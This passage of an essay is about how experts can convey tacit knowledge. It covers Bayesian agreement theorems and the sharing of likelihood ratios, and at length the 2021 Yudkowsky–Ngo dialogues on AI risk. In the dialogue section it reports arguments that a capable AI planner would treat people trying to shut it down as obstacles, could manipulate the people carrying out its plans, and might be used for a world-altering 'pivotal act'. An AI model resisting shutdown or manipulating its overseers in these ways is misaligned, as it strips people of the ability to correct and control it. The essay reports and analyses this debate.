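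Most of these remedies try to make experts better at ignoring what they know. Tullis and Feder argue that this may be the wrong goal. As their participants learned the answers, they relied less on their own experience, which was reasonable because it had become a poorer guide to what novices know. But they had nothing better to use, so their estimates became noisier. When the researchers reduced people's reliance on their own knowledge, people did not get better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Earlier studies had more success by giving people information about the particular person whose knowledge they were judging.

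Experts can find gaps in their own knowledge by trying to write out the whole explanation. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people who did this were surprised by the limits of their understanding, and even highly educated people had overrated their ability to explain topics close to what they had studied. But the exercise doesn't show what a listener is missing. To find that out, the surveyor has to ask a question the buyer can't answer with a nod, such as what the buyer thinks will happen to the ground under that corner after a dry summer.

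Another option is to have someone who has only just understood the idea explain it. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur once spent ten minutes failing to explain a puzzling question to 150 students in a lecture. He then told them to discuss it with each other, and by his account they worked it out within three minutes. He had no comparison group, and his own explanation may have helped them more than he thought. But a student who was confused a minute ago still remembers what was confusing, and can see whether their neighbour is confused about the same thing.

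## What is lost when only the conclusion is exchanged

Explaining takes so much work that people might prefer to skip it and just tell each other how confident they are. In theory, perfectly rational people could settle their disagreements this way. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion a "powerful summary of everything that person knows".

### Aumann's theorem

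Bayesians start with a probability for every possible state of the world, their prior, and revise it by the rules of probability as they learn more. The revised probabilities are their posteriors. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two Bayesians have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

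Aumann called the result mathematically trivial, and a simple example shows how the proof works. Suppose a school sorts its pupils into classes and also into houses. If 40% of the pupils in every class walk to school, then 40% of all pupils walk, so the figure can't be 50% in every house. The pupils stand for possible states of the world. One person learns from their evidence which class the true state is in, and the other learns which house. If it is common knowledge that the first person says 40% and the second says 50%, then the figure must be 40% in every class and 50% in every house, which is impossible.

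Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, which could be cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether it is from the lower pair or the upper pair. Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Ann puts the chance at 50%, and Ben, who has ruled out the 4, puts it at one in three. Ann knows the card is the 1 or the 2, so she can work out Ben's estimate, and he can work out hers because it would be 50% for either pair. They still disagree because Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his estimate. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, and then Ann couldn't rule out that he had seen the 4.

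They can resolve this by talking. Once Ben says "one in three", Ann knows that he knows she can rule out the 4. If she had been told that the card was one of the upper two, she would now be certain it was the 3 and drop to zero. Instead she repeats 50%, from which Ben learns that the card is not the 3, and he moves to 50% too.

John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such a conversation always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and there are finitely many things each might have learned. But they can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any given number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. *Rational Dialogues* (2023), by the same two researchers, proved that any finite series of announced probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people, unless one claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In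 one of its examples, an expert says 75% every time, while a student replies 25%, then 25% again, then 75%. Someone who saw only these numbers could not tell whether the student had been stubborn or had been working something out.

### Two random bits

People can also agree without learning anything. Suppose a computer generates two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ann sees the first, Ben sees the second, and each estimates the probability that the bits match. Whatever Ann sees, Ben's bit is equally likely to be the same or different, so she says 50%. Ben says 50% for the same reason. Each would have said this whichever bit they had seen, so they learn nothing from each other, however often they repeat their estimates. Aumann's theorem holds, since their probabilities are equal and common knowledge. But if Ann told Ben that her bit was a 1, he would know whether the bits matched.

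Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew of such cases and proved that they are rare. If each bit instead had a 51% chance of being a 1, a person who saw a 1 would say 51% and a person who saw a 0 would say 49%, so their estimates would reveal their bits. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with dice. If two people each roll a fair die in private, both put the chance of a match at one in six, whatever they rolled. If each face instead has a slightly different probability, ranging from 16.4% to 17.0%, a person's estimate reveals their roll.

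This only works if people announce very exact probabilities. Anyone who rounded to the nearest five percentage points would say 15% whatever they rolled with the loaded dice. Experts usually round at least that much, and often just say "probably". For example, a soil engineer may know that a house stands on clay but not that there is a willow in the garden, while a gardener knows about the willow but not the clay. Each might put the risk of subsidence at about 20%. If they compare only their numbers, they may find the agreement reassuring, though anyone who knew both facts would be worried.

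### Two reports of 80%

Suppose two people start at even odds on a claim, look at evidence, and each report 80%. That is odds of 4 to 1, so each person's evidence has multiplied the odds by four. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if both relied on the same soil report alone, there is only one piece of evidence and the answer is still 80%. Someone who is given only the two 80% figures can't tell which case applies.

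Perfect Bayesians would have to allow for both possibilities. If they initially thought it equally likely that they had seen the same evidence or independent evidence of the same strength, they would settle on odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%. That is the best they can do with the numbers alone, but they would reach a different answer if they knew which case they were in. They could find out by asking each other what they had read.

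You also can't tell from a probability how much evidence is behind it, as Aumann illustrated with a coin. Someone who starts out considering every possible bias equally likely should give heads a two-thirds chance on the next toss after seeing one head, and also after seeing three heads and a tail. If Ann says two-thirds and Ben says one-third, the pooled answer depends on how many tosses each has seen. It is a half if each has seen one, but four-sevenths (about 57%) if Ann has seen four and Ben only one. The theorem implies that they would reach agreement if they kept exchanging revised probabilities, but they could also just say how many tosses they had seen.

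### Sharing the strength of the evidence

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who sees the evidence can multiply their previous odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds. The blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* recommends that people share these ratios rather than their final probabilities.

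In the post's example, Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is unfair, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Jane tosses five heads and puts the probability that the coin is unfair at 65%. James tosses four heads and a tail, and puts it at 39%. Averaging their answers gives 52%. But Jane's tosses are about 7.6 times as likely with an unfair coin as with a fair one, and James's about 2.5 times, so together they multiply the starting odds of 1 to 4 by about 19. The right answer is 83%, which is higher than either estimate.

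Likelihood ratios are useful because they separate what someone has observed from what they assumed beforehand. Suppose two surveyors each put the chance of subsidence at 10%. One hasn't visited the house and knows only that one house in ten on the street has subsidence. The other started at even odds because the owner had reported a crack, but then found brickwork that was nine times as likely if the ground was firm. A buyer who already knows about the street learns nothing from the first surveyor, but should divide the odds of subsidence by nine after hearing about the brickwork from the second.

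The advice matters most when people don't know each other's priors, because otherwise they can work out the ratios from the final probabilities. Exchanging ratios also can't resolve the case of the two 80% reports, because both people would report a ratio of four whether or not they had read the same document. According to the post, people who combine ratios that aren't independent may talk each other into unjustifiably extreme beliefs. To check whether their ratios are independent, they have to say what their evidence is, which means giving some of their reasons.

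### How long agreement takes

Rational people might still disagree in practice if it took them too long to reach agreement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected as much when he began the work for *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), but he found that the conversation can be surprisingly short. Suppose two Bayesians with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, and want to be within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They need at most

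1 / (δε²)

messages, regardless of how much each of them knows. Aaronson's proof follows the square of their estimates, averaged over everything they might have seen. Each message that leaves them too likely to disagree raises this average by more than δε², and it can never exceed 1.

One of Aaronson's examples is the chance that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. He remarked that the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour and, with a probability of 75%, agree to within 25 percentage points. By his calculation, they would need at most 64 messages, or about one a minute. Calculating what to say is much harder. Aaronson found a method for people with limited computing power, but the work it requires grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), where ε is the allowed gap between their estimates and δ is the allowed probability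 of exceeding it. Both are 0.25 in this example, which already makes the expression 262,144. He admitted that the method wasn't practical.

The limit also doesn't guarantee that the agreed estimate is any good. Ann and Ben, with their random bits, agree before they exchange any messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result left open when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. Researchers have since found conditions under which agreement is as good as pooling all the information. But *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) argues that several of these conditions hold only for problems that need little communication. In the version it studies, people tell each other which action they think is best, and the value of agreement falls exponentially as a problem requires more communication.

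Some of those conditions require that one person's information can partly substitute for another's. The facts about the clay and the willow are nearly the opposite, because neither means much without the other. An expert's model contains many facts of this kind, so the numbers are likely to leave out much of what makes the model useful.

### Where priors come from

People may also disagree because they started with different priors. Aumann recognised that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, and that this might count against the assumption of a common prior. He didn't think it was conclusive, because such people might suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

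The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that people who blame a disagreement on their different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each considers what they would have believed before receiving any prior, when they could still be uncertain about which prior each of them would get. Hanson requires an astronomer's actual prior to match what they would have concluded from that position on learning who had received which prior. If an astronomer thinks the two priors were just as likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe, then the priors must agree about its size. To go on disagreeing, each astronomer has to believe that their own prior tracks the truth better than their colleague's. Ordinary genetic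 inheritance gives them no reason to think so, because someone who inherits a gene for optimism doesn't inherit it because the world justifies optimism.

Hanson's requirement is open to question. It requires people to treat having a particular prior as evidence that the prior is right. Someone who thinks "if a lunatic had designed my brain, I would believe crazy things" fails the requirement, although the thought seems sensible. The LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", but says it would strongly support common priors if it were right.

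When experts and novices disagree, much of what looks like a difference in priors probably comes from cases the expert has seen but can no longer list, such as the surveyor's few hundred walls.

### What real experts would have to do

Real conversations don't look much like Bayesian ones. In a Bayesian conversation, if Ben thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Ann tells him she thinks it is 90%, she should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%. But Aaronson points out that people don't usually enter arguments expecting to convince anyone or to be convinced. Common knowledge in the strict sense may also be impossible if people are unsure exactly when a message will arrive. That would undermine Aumann's proof, though *Contra Common Knowledge* notes that other arguments against rational disagreement don't depend on it.

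People would also have to work backwards from each other's numbers. Bayesians who trade probabilities, as described in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, each deduce what the other must have observed, rather than just moving closer together. According to the LessWrong review, a human who tried this would probably soon get stuck: "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing". Geanakoplos (2021) compares the perfect reasoner of economic models to Sherlock Holmes and suspects that most people are more like Dr Watson.

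Sharing likelihood ratios leaves the listener less to deduce, but it requires the expert to know more about what persuaded them. A surveyor who recognises a sinking corner at a glance may not know how much the crack and the tree each contributed to that judgement. An expert who is wrong about which detail persuaded them will report a ratio for the wrong evidence.

Even an accurate ratio is only useful if both people understand the claim the same way. The theorem assumes that they share a list of possible states of the world and that each knows what the other could have learned in each state. A buyer who thinks the willow's roots are pushing the wall over doesn't have shrinking clay on their list, and may apply the surveyor's ratio to the roots.

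The same problem arises in disagreements about AI. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* suggests exploring how people's ways of thinking about human behaviour lead them to start with different views on AI or to interpret the same evidence differently. A likelihood ratio depends on what each hypothesis predicts, so two people who understand a hypothesis differently may disagree about whether an observation supports it.

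Even when both people understand the hypothesis, a ratio applies only to the evidence at hand, so the buyer will have to ask the surveyor for a new one at the next house.

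## The 2021 discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo

In late 2021, Yudkowsky tried to teach Richard Ngo the model behind his own pessimism about AI, rather than give him a probability or a ratio. They talked by text in a chat channel run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation where Yudkowsky works, and his colleague Nate Soares moderated. The published logs are almost unedited and include the participants' summaries and their corrections to each other's summaries.

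Yudkowsky had better conditions than most explainers get, because Ngo already knew his writing and offered to stop arguing and try to learn. They talked for more than three hours on 5 September and again on 8 September, then held further sessions. At the end of the first of these, Ngo said that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not changed his mind much.

### Red cars and blue cars

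Ngo hoped that AI systems could do much of the work of solving alignment before any of them became dangerous. As a simpler case, he asked whether an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the outside world. He suggested that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, like taking over a tribe. An AI trained only on mathematics would have no such history. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Both men's remarks about GPT-3 describe a system that far more capable ones have since replaced.

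Yudkowsky did not rule out a safe theorem-prover, but he thought Ngo was imagining the abilities as more separate than they are. Natural selection shaped human brains through tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be able to prove theorems too. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. If it learns to do that very well, it will also be very close to driving blue cars, even if it has never driven one and its makers don't want it to, because nearly everything it has learned applies to both. Similarly, he expected an AI that could do sufficiently difficult scientific work to be close to one that could take over the world.

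The analogy makes Yudkowsky's conclusion clear, but it is convincing about cars because people already know that paint doesn't affect how a car drives. Ngo had no comparable knowledge of what goes on inside an AI that proves theorems. Someone who thought that proving theorems was more like driving a train could accept everything Yudkowsky said about cars without accepting his conclusion about AI.

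Ngo therefore suggested that they look at what the two tasks have in common. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't had much luck explaining that, to Ngo or to anyone else.

### Asking for the update in advance

Yudkowsky then asked Ngo to correct for his own ignorance. He argued that people who don't know how two abilities work will predictably underestimate how much they share. In a later session he used a watch as an example. Someone who has never seen inside one could think the minute hand and the second hand are two unconnected things that move at different speeds. Anyone who opens the case finds that they share a battery and a timing mechanism. Yudkowsky thought that a person who could guess how such a discovery would change their view should change it that way at once.

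A Bayesian's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning more. Suppose Ngo gave a claim 30%, but thought there was a three in four chance that studying the details would move him to 60%, and a one in four chance that it would move him to 20%. The average is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, so his probability should already be 50%.

But the principle only covers changes of mind that come from evidence. Someone might be sure that ten years in a sect would convert them, but that gives them no reason to convert today. Ngo also needed a reason to think that the missing details were true and would support Yudkowsky's conclusion. He hadn't seen any of them, so he mostly had to take Yudkowsky's word for it, which made the argument close to a request for deference.

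Ngo also saw the opposite bias, in which people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that every thinking being can both see and hear. Ignorance can make abilities look too separate or too closely connected, and it takes some knowledge of the details to tell which mistake a person is making.

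In a later session, Yudkowsky applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He said that learning anything specific about how an AGI would use computation should make people trust comparisons with the human brain less. Ngo gave a counterexample in which learning more had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once been fairly convinced that AI would advance very fast, because humans had pulled away from other apes so quickly by evolutionary standards. After thinking about how that happened, he concluded that a sharp change in culture was part of the cause and that nothing similar would happen when people train AIs.

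Yudkowsky replied by adding that developers can run more and more of an AI but nobody can enlarge a brain. Ngo said he had become less convinced by this argument too, because it was hard to make a trained neural network of that time use more computing power. Soares then asked Yudkowsky to clarify his claim or back down from it. Yudkowsky said that he didn't know how to make the abstract argument for the question Ngo cared about.

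When two people say that learning the details moved their views in opposite directions, they have to compare the details and can't just appeal to where learning usually leads. Ngo's one counterexample doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, though, and he may have drawn the wrong lesson from the chimpanzees.

### Skill that comes only with practice

Yudkowsky attributed the failure to Ngo's lack of practice. He recalled Richard Feynman's story about physics students who had learned that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects, but did not realise that this applied to sunlight coming off water. Yudkowsky wanted people to recognise consequentialism the way the students should have recognised water as a medium with an index. He uses "consequentialism" to mean the structure of any process that selects actions by their outcomes, whether or not it reasons about those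 outcomes in words.

Yudkowsky said that two examples, human intelligence and natural selection, had not been enough for him to grasp the general idea. He understood it only when he wrote a story about time travel in a universe that allows no contradictions. For the story's time loop to be consistent, events had to lead to the traveller going back. The people who built the time machine died because they would otherwise have prevented the trip. Although nothing in the loop was thinking, it steered events toward the trip as ruthlessly as a planner would.

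Yudkowsky later told people to picture a dangerous AI as a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. He thought this didn't work because they hadn't done the same "homework problems" as he had. If he was right, he had given them a good label for cases they had never worked through. A surveyor who describes a crack as "a willow crack" would have the same trouble with a buyer who has never seen one.

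On 8 September, the two men discussed the example of a cat catching a mouse. Ngo asked where in the cat the consequentialism happens, and suggested that it might be between the part of the brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves the limbs. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't happen in any one part. He said that each time the cat fails to catch a mouse, parts of its brain change slightly, and over time they all come to work towards catching mice. He noticed himself thinking, "But how could you not see that when looking at a cat?" Ngo said that he did see something when he looked at a cat, but couldn't tell how well it matched Yudkowsky's concept.

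Yudkowsky twice asked Ngo to predict what he would say. The first time, he asked Ngo to guess why he, Yudkowsky, thought solving scientific problems would be much harder for an AI than proving theorems. Ngo guessed that people would have to understand and judge the solutions, whereas a machine can check a proof. Then he guessed that science needs a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted both guesses, though he reworded the second somewhat, and added that scientists also have to plan experiments.

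Ngo's second, harder question was why a system that produces plans couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it chose. He predicted Yudkowsky would say that such a system might learn to produce plans that people approve of, rather than good plans. Yudkowsky instead answered that a plan is already a route to an outcome, so any system that outputs effective plans is doing consequentialist work, however it produces them. He compared Ngo's request to asking for water that isn't wet. Ngo had learned enough to anticipate some of Yudkowsky's objections, but could not yet reproduce the idea that Yudkowsky thought connected them.

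Yudkowsky did then set one exercise. He told Ngo to imagine a planner that only considers hypothetical problems, and to notice that it becomes dangerous if someone describes the real world to it as a hypothetical, even though the machine itself hasn't changed. Ngo felt that they were getting closer, but he soon suggested a planner that would give only the broad outline of each plan, which he hoped would leave less room for manipulating the people who carried it out. Yudkowsky found this familiar. He had complained that morning that people who accept the refutation of one perpetual motion machine go off and design a more complicated one. Ngo thought it was a reasonable way to find out how far the argument extended. Someone could ask Ngo's question either because they had missed the principle or because they had found an exception to it.

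### An exercise with money

In the next session, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to utility, a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. For each action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky told Ngo that to understand the concept as he did, "you would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He did suggest one type of exercise, in which the learner studies an agent whose choices seem to violate expected utility and works out how to take its money. He thought doing this a few dozen times might help.

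In the standard example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to exchange anything for something it prefers. Suppose it has C. A trader offers it B for C and £1, then A for B and £1, and finally C for A and £1. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with C again, £3 poorer. After ten rounds it has lost £30. No set of utilities could describe these preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A.

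Memorising this example would not be enough, because the next agent could look quite different. For example, someone might pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. They spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather, although their preferences aren't circular. The fault is in their probabilities, which add up to 120%. In Yudkowsky's own example, someone trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. They have lost an apple, even if each trade seemed fair.

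Yudkowsky hoped that people who had done enough of these exercises would also start to notice coherence, such as when a cat crosses a room without tripping over itself. In both the cat and a good trader, the parts don't work against each other. He thought training would tend to make an AI coherent in this sense, because training penalises waste.

The exercises alone can't establish that. They show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money if it keeps accepting bad trades, but a person might notice what was happening and stop, or never meet anyone who tried to exploit them. The exercises also don't show how far training would remove inconsistencies in a real AI.

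Ngo proposed a harder case, in which an agent turns down money because of a concept like honour. Yudkowsky replied that one might be able to see honour as something that helps the agent get to a destination. Ngo thought he meant that the agent itself would see honour this way, and objected that people often don't. Yudkowsky had meant an outside observer, and they took about twelve minutes to find the misunderstanding. A written exercise with a worked answer might have exposed it sooner.

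### Gravity and probability

Ngo also asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. He intended this as a quick question, but it led to a long argument about standards of evidence.

Yudkowsky first offered the Apollo programme as evidence, since humans went to the moon even though natural selection had trained them to run around the savanna. Ngo asked again for predictions. Yudkowsky said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He admitted that these were not advance predictions, but thought they seemed unimpressive only because everyone already knew them, just as nobody is impressed when evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex.

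Ngo worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and he thought testable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and people have already seen what both of them do. He said that people who refused to reason from these examples would end up using some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of predictions about them more worrying. Yudkowsky later asked whether Ngo had applied the same standard to an essay by Paul Christiano on the speed of AI progress. This was a fair challenge, but a double standard on Ngo's part would not have made expected utility theory any better tested.

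Soares suggested that each of them paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Ngo protested elsewhere that he had never recommended helplessness. In the first session, Yudkowsky had also doubted that he could summarise Ngo's position "in a non-straw way", since he couldn't see why Ngo thought theorem-proving was relevant to alignment research. Ngo explained that he had chosen theorem-proving as a clearer example of solving scientific problems. This probably made Yudkowsky's task harder, because it is difficult to work out what a listener is missing if you can't state the listener's view.

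Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the dispute in public comments, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted at the start of a later log by Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newtonian gravity as the same kind of idea. Newton's theory makes claims about the world, and astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic or calculus, which people use to organise what they know. It would have been strange to ask Newton for proof that calculus was powerful, but sensible to ask how he knew that his equations fitted the movements of the planets. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should likewise ask how we know that real minds come close to the abstraction.

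Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense at all. He compared his position to hearing George Soros say that his theory of reflexivity predicts some event. The listener can't check the claim because the theory isn't well enough defined. Ngo said the most reliable solution would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction. Since that was proving so difficult, Ngo had asked for impressive advance predictions as a backup, to help him distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

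Yudkowsky was right that nobody tests probability theory as they test a theory of gravity, and the mathematics of expected utility is equally well defined. But he was also applying the idea to cats, natural selection and AI systems that did not exist yet, and Ngo was asking whether those applications followed from the mathematics. One could test this without waiting for a discovery like that of Neptune, by having several people who claim to understand consequentialism separately classify unfamiliar systems and then compare their answers. If they mostly agreed, the concept would at least be definite enough to share, though it might still be wrong about AI.

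### Answers made for one listener

Yudkowsky chose his arguments to address whatever Ngo found hard to accept. He said he would have talked about different things with someone else, and that he had rarely mentioned consequentialism until people started arguing about it. He considered it an obvious background fact, but anyone who read the logs would see him return to it for hours and naturally conclude that it was the foundation of his view.

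Ngo wrote in his own summary that "the core concept" people had trouble grasping was consequentialism, and Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a". Ngo also called the time machine a particularly helpful thought experiment, because Yudkowsky had said how much it had helped him. Yudkowsky changed that description to "attempted explanatory" and remarked that most readers had probably not understood the thought experiment. He was puzzled that Ngo so often took whatever Yudkowsky had just talked about to be Yudkowsky's key idea.

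The same thing happened in November when Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, drafted a summary of the debate for his newsletter. The summary opened with what Shah called Yudkowsky's "main argument". In an email exchange, Yudkowsky asked him not to use the phrase, because he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions. Shah accepted this but wanted to know what role the argument did play. He thought it might be one of several independent arguments, in which case refuting it would barely affect Yudkowsky's view. It might also be the main one with unusual emphases, or something Yudkowsky hardly thought about that had happened to come up. Shah said that if Yudkowsky couldn't tell him, he would call it Yudkowsky's argument in this dialogue.

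Yudkowsky's request was reasonable. He made a similar one in a note at the top of the published logs, where he pointed out that "Eliezer replied that" reports what he said, while "Eliezer thinks the key point is" guesses at what is in his mind. Shah's question was also reasonable, because someone who has heard only one of an expert's arguments can't tell how much of the expert's judgment rests on it. If every listener gets a different set of arguments, critics may never learn which ones the expert relies on.

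Some misunderstandings arose from single words. When Yudkowsky talked about hoping for a "miracle", Ngo thought he meant an event with a negligible chance of happening, but Yudkowsky meant a favourable surprise that people should prepare for. Ngo asked how likely it was that one would save humanity. Yudkowsky said less than 10%, and attributed much of that to how unprepared people were to take advantage of one. Ngo then became significantly less confident about how much they disagreed. Shah had a similar misunderstanding when he wrote that Yudkowsky found one of Ngo's proposals plausible, based on a line in which Yudkowsky called it "among the more plausible" miracles.

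### Details kept back

Yudkowsky also left some things out on purpose. He distrusted comparisons with the brain partly because of his specific ideas about how to build AGI, but if those ideas were correct, publishing them might help someone build a dangerous system. He told Ngo that it would be "a disservice to Earth" to state a true theory of AGI capabilities, while an argument based on a false one would be unsound. This was partly why he wanted Ngo to accept the direction of the update without the details.

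Yudkowsky withheld another detail for political reasons. He thought that whoever first built AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world, which he called a pivotal act. His stock example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that would melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said this was a stand-in for a different act that would be easier to align but that he did not want to name. Under the published log, a reader asked why aligning such machines would be much harder than aligning self-driving cars. Another explained that the hard part was aligning the AI that would design the machines. The first reader then proposed ways to make that AI safer, so they were still discussing an example that Yudkowsky had said he would not choose.

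As with Harry Collins's laser builders, outsiders can't tell how much Yudkowsky could have explained if he had been willing to. Secrecy also puts the expert at a disadvantage, because listeners can't distinguish a strong argument that is too dangerous to publish from a weak one.

Ngo became more sympathetic when Yudkowsky did describe something in detail. Ngo asked what mental steps an AI would need to invent nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky chose steps that he hoped would be useless to AI developers, including discarding generalisations that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask. He also argued that nobody could train an AI on a billion simulated examples of such work, because the simulations would be too expensive. Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to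 the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump in AI abilities, and it made him expect AGI to take longer. He wasn't sure how much of the effect came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

### Whether there was a clear concept to pass on

If Ngo's suspicion was correct, more exercises would not have helped, because Yudkowsky would have been trying to teach a concept with no definite content outside its formal examples. Their attempts to find a test give Ngo's suspicion some support. Yudkowsky believed that GPT-3 had memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns and lacked the deep thinking that science requires. Ngo suggested having a person of well below average ability study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison would be unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. Ngo then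 imagined a later model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do this by repeating points from the internet and still be unable to do science.

Both answers are defensible, but they left Ngo with few observations that would show whether a system was thinking deeply. Yudkowsky did make specific predictions elsewhere. He predicted, for example, that no AI would be able to make two strawberries identical at the cellular level before an AI capable of ending the world existed. But the success or failure of such forecasts is better evidence about whether to trust him than about whether Ngo understood him.

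There is some evidence that Yudkowsky could pass on his underlying model. After the second session, Soares wrote his own account of what he thought Yudkowsky had been trying to say. He compared a workable plan to a laser, in which the photons all go the same way. A plan that has to succeed in spite of obstacles needs ways of getting back on course, and people who try to shut an AI down are one more obstacle. We would therefore be asking for a plan that corrects for everything except us. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy, so at least one other person could extend the idea in a way he recognised. But Soares had been his colleague for years. Yudkowsky also qualified his approval by adding that he already knew why the conclusion was true, so the analogy could make sense to him whether or not it explained the idea to anyone else.

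It is also possible, as Soares suspected, that Ngo understood the argument well enough but disagreed with a later step. Soares thought Ngo might accept that laser-like plans are dangerous but believe that less powerful systems could save the world first. Shah had a similar kind of disagreement with Yudkowsky. He said he strongly agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that this is a major source of danger, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thought such reasoning might turn out to be aimed at good enough goals without much effort. Yudkowsky corrected several parts of Shah's summary, so they did not fully share a model, but more homework on consequentialism would not have removed this disagreement.

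Ngo expected to move toward Yudkowsky's views after thinking about them more, though probably not most of the way. Some readers of the logs understood less than he did. One asked what "consequentialist" meant, and learned that Yudkowsky had borrowed the word from moral philosophy and given it a new sense. Under the log of the next session, another reader asked for a short summary. Someone wrote one of several hundred words, which the reader said helped a little but was still too long. The next summary was a single sentence saying that the two men disagreed about how hard alignment is and had discussed various things that might explain why.

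## Whether to trust a conclusion nobody can fully explain

A reader who gives up on the logs still has to decide how worried to be about AI. A buyer is in the same position when a surveyor condemns a wall but can only say that it looks wrong. Neither can inspect the model behind the conclusion, so they need some other way to judge whether that conclusion rests on a good one.

An expert's difficulty in explaining a conclusion is almost no help in deciding whether to trust it. Suppose 80% of experts with a sound but tacit model would struggle to explain a verdict, and so would 80% of those whose reasons are confabulated. Then the likelihood ratio is one, and seeing an expert struggle shouldn't change the listener's confidence in the verdict. The real percentages probably differ from each other, but it's hard to say which is higher. Fluency isn't a good sign either, since Nisbett and Wilson's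 shoppers easily found reasons for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings.

### What a novice can check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without first becoming an expert. He listed five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, the ratings and credentials that other experts have given them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

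Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thought they could still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. He warned that a quick, smooth speaker may just be a practised debater. The test is also less reliable when knowledge is tacit, because it favours whoever can put their reasons into words. Yudkowsky did badly on it when he told Ngo that he didn't know how to make his own argument. But a surveyor who has spent thirty years inspecting cracked walls might also lose a debate to a clever law student, despite knowing more about them.

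Interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the AI dispute, companies that sell AI have a reason to think it is safe, while people who work on preventing a catastrophe have a reason to think one is likely. People who find AI frightening are also more likely to spend years studying it, which may partly explain the alarm among those who know the subject.

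### Borrowed opinions

It seems natural to go by what most experts think, but Goldman showed that this can mislead even if all of them are reliable. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are right exactly as often as he is, but hearing from them gives a listener no extra reason to believe him. What matters is how much more likely a second person is to agree with the first when the first is right:

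P(second agrees | first believes it and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first believes it and it is false)

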